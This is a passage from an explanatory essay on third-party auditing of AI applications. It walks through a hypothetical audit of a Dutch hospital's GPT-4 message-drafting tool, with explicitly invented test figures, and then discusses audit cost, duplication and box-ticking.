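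Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the IVO would then retest the correction and check that it hadn't caused new problems. Unresolved faults would stay visible in the record. This would help hospitals considerably, because developers rarely respond publicly to outside findings.

### A hospital's drafting tool, from triage to re-audit

The Groningen drafting tool can show how these parts might fit together. No such scheme exists in the Netherlands, and the test results below are invented.

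The first step is to apply the regulator's criteria. The tool handles sensitive data about sick people, and a wrong drug dose could cause serious harm, but a doctor approves each reply and the patient can write back. It would be reasonable to require an outside audit for messages about medications and test results, and leave paperwork and general questions to the hospital's own checks. But the software sorts the messages into these categories, and a medication question filed under paperwork would escape the audit, so the auditor has to examine the sorting as well.

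The fund's administrator assigns an IVO that is designated for clinical text and has staff who read Dutch. The evaluation boundary covers a specified version of GPT-4, Epic's prompts, the facts the software takes from the chart, and the departments that use the tool. It excludes messages about children and messages in languages other than Dutch.

The IVO then reads the upstream auditors' reports. The auditor of GPT-4 has tested for memorised private text and checked how OpenAI releases its models, so the IVO doesn't repeat that work. The auditor also reports that nobody tested medical Dutch, so the IVO must test it itself. Epic's auditor has examined the prompts and lists what the hospital must do: train its doctors, keep the block on sending drafts automatically, and regularly review a sample of drafts that doctors left unchanged. The IVO finds that the hospital does the first two but has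 never reviewed any unchanged drafts.

For the main test, the IVO runs 600 old messages about medications and results through the tool. Two clinicians compare each draft with the patient's chart, while a simple program checks drug names and doses. They find no dangerous errors, so the true rate is probably below about 0.5%.

The IVO also plants 40 dangerous errors in drafts inside a dummy system and asks doctors from two departments to answer the messages. The oncologists miss 10% of the errors and the neurologists 35%. The risk to patients depends on all three figures:

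share of replies with a dangerous error = share started from a draft × error rate of drafts × share of errors missed

With the real study's shares of replies started from a draft, and an error rate as high as 0.5%, the results would be

oncology: 0.21 × 0.005 × 0.10 ≈ 1 in 9,500 replies

neurology: 0.95 × 0.005 × 0.35 ≈ 1 in 600 replies

The risk is about 16 times as high in neurology, with the same model and prompts. These estimates are rough, because 40 planted errors are few and doctors may be more careful when they know someone is testing them. The IVO also interviews patients and finds, say, that some hadn't realised software was involved and would have asked more questions if they had.

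The IVO reports favourably on oncology but reports a deficiency in neurology, so the hospital makes doctors confirm every drug dose separately before they can send a reply. The IVO repeats the planted-error test to see whether this works. The hospital gets the full report, Epic and OpenAI get the parts about their own systems, and patients can read a public statement of what the IVO checked and what it left out. The health regulator, not the IVO, decides whether the hospital may keep using the tool in neurology, in line with Kalkar and colleagues' principle that findings are "evidence, not verdicts".

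Six months later, Epic switches to a newer model. The findings on draft errors and memorised text lapse, but those on staff training and the block on automatic sending still hold because neither has changed. Epic gives notice of the switch, and the IVO runs the same 600 messages through the new model with the same prompts. Clinicians compare each pair of drafts without knowing which model wrote which. They rate 581 pairs equal, prefer the old model's draft in 15 and the new model's in 4. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time, so the new model is probably worse at something.

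Most of the 15 worse drafts turn out to concern patients who take blood thinners. The IVO writes a fictional message that reproduces the fault and sends it to Epic, which finds that changing the prompt doesn't help and passes the message to OpenAI. Meanwhile, the hospital turns off drafts for medication messages. Once the fault is fixed, the IVO reruns the test. A few weeks later, it also runs a smaller version of the planted-error test, because doctors may check the new drafts less carefully if they are better written.

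### Too many applications, and too much cost

The obvious difficulty is the number of applications. Nobody could do all this for millions of products, and under Kalkar and colleagues' plan nobody would have to, since most uses of AI, such as drafting marketing emails, wouldn't need an outside audit. Relying on shared audits reduces the work further. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same product and a separate audit takes 100 hours, at the upper end of what was common in Singapore. Auditing each hospital from scratch would take 30,000 hours. One 300-hour audit of the product, plus 25 hours at each hospital, would take

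300 + (300 × 25) = 7,800 hours,

or about a quarter as much. Nearly all the remaining work is local, so making the shared audit cheaper would hardly help. A regulator that wanted to save more could have auditors visit a random sample of hospitals each year, though it would then miss problems at the others.

Cost would still burden small organisations. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the pilot's testing firms, points to the cost and complexity of testing for companies without deep expertise or large security budgets. His firm sells such testing, but the fact that poorer hospitals test least supports his point. Sliding-scale fees would help clinics pay. Sharing test messages would also help them, because suitable data was the scarcest resource in the Singapore pilot.

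### Duplication and box-ticking

A company that sells a hiring tool in New York and Europe might face several audits of the same software. Regulators could reduce this repetition by accepting one another's evidence when the software version, its use and the audit method match. Some repetition is still useful because a second review can find problems the first missed, as the State Comptroller's did in New York. Rechecking a random sample would keep much of that benefit without making every company repeat the whole audit.

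Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a standard has to be specific enough for different auditors to apply it in the same way, and companies can then aim at what it measures. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that New York's law has this weakness because it requires audits to measure bias but not accuracy. An employer that picked applicants by lottery would get excellent impact ratios. Some interviewees thought an imperfect standard was a useful start, while others feared it would make auditing an empty exercise.

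One interviewee suggested templates for common applications such as hiring, where people's concerns are already well known. A hiring template could require auditors to check accuracy alongside the impact ratio, at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Auditors would still need the freedom to look beyond the template. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends starting with the risks of the particular system and then deciding how much testing those risks justify. The oversight body in Kalkar and colleagues' plan could also check the quality of finished audits, not just whether the auditor had filled in every section.

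In their 2024 blueprint, Mökander and colleagues also respond to the objection that people disagree about what is fair, so no audit can prove a system ethical. They accept this, but argue that an audit can reveal hidden choices. In the sepsis example, an auditor could show a hospital how many more false alarms it would get for each extra case it caught, and leave the choice to the hospital and its patients.

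The other objection is that developers and hobbyists keep retraining open models and uploading new versions, so an auditor can't tell which version to examine, or when. Organising audits around applications makes both much easier to decide. The auditor examines the copy the hospital is running, and examines it again when the hospital replaces it.
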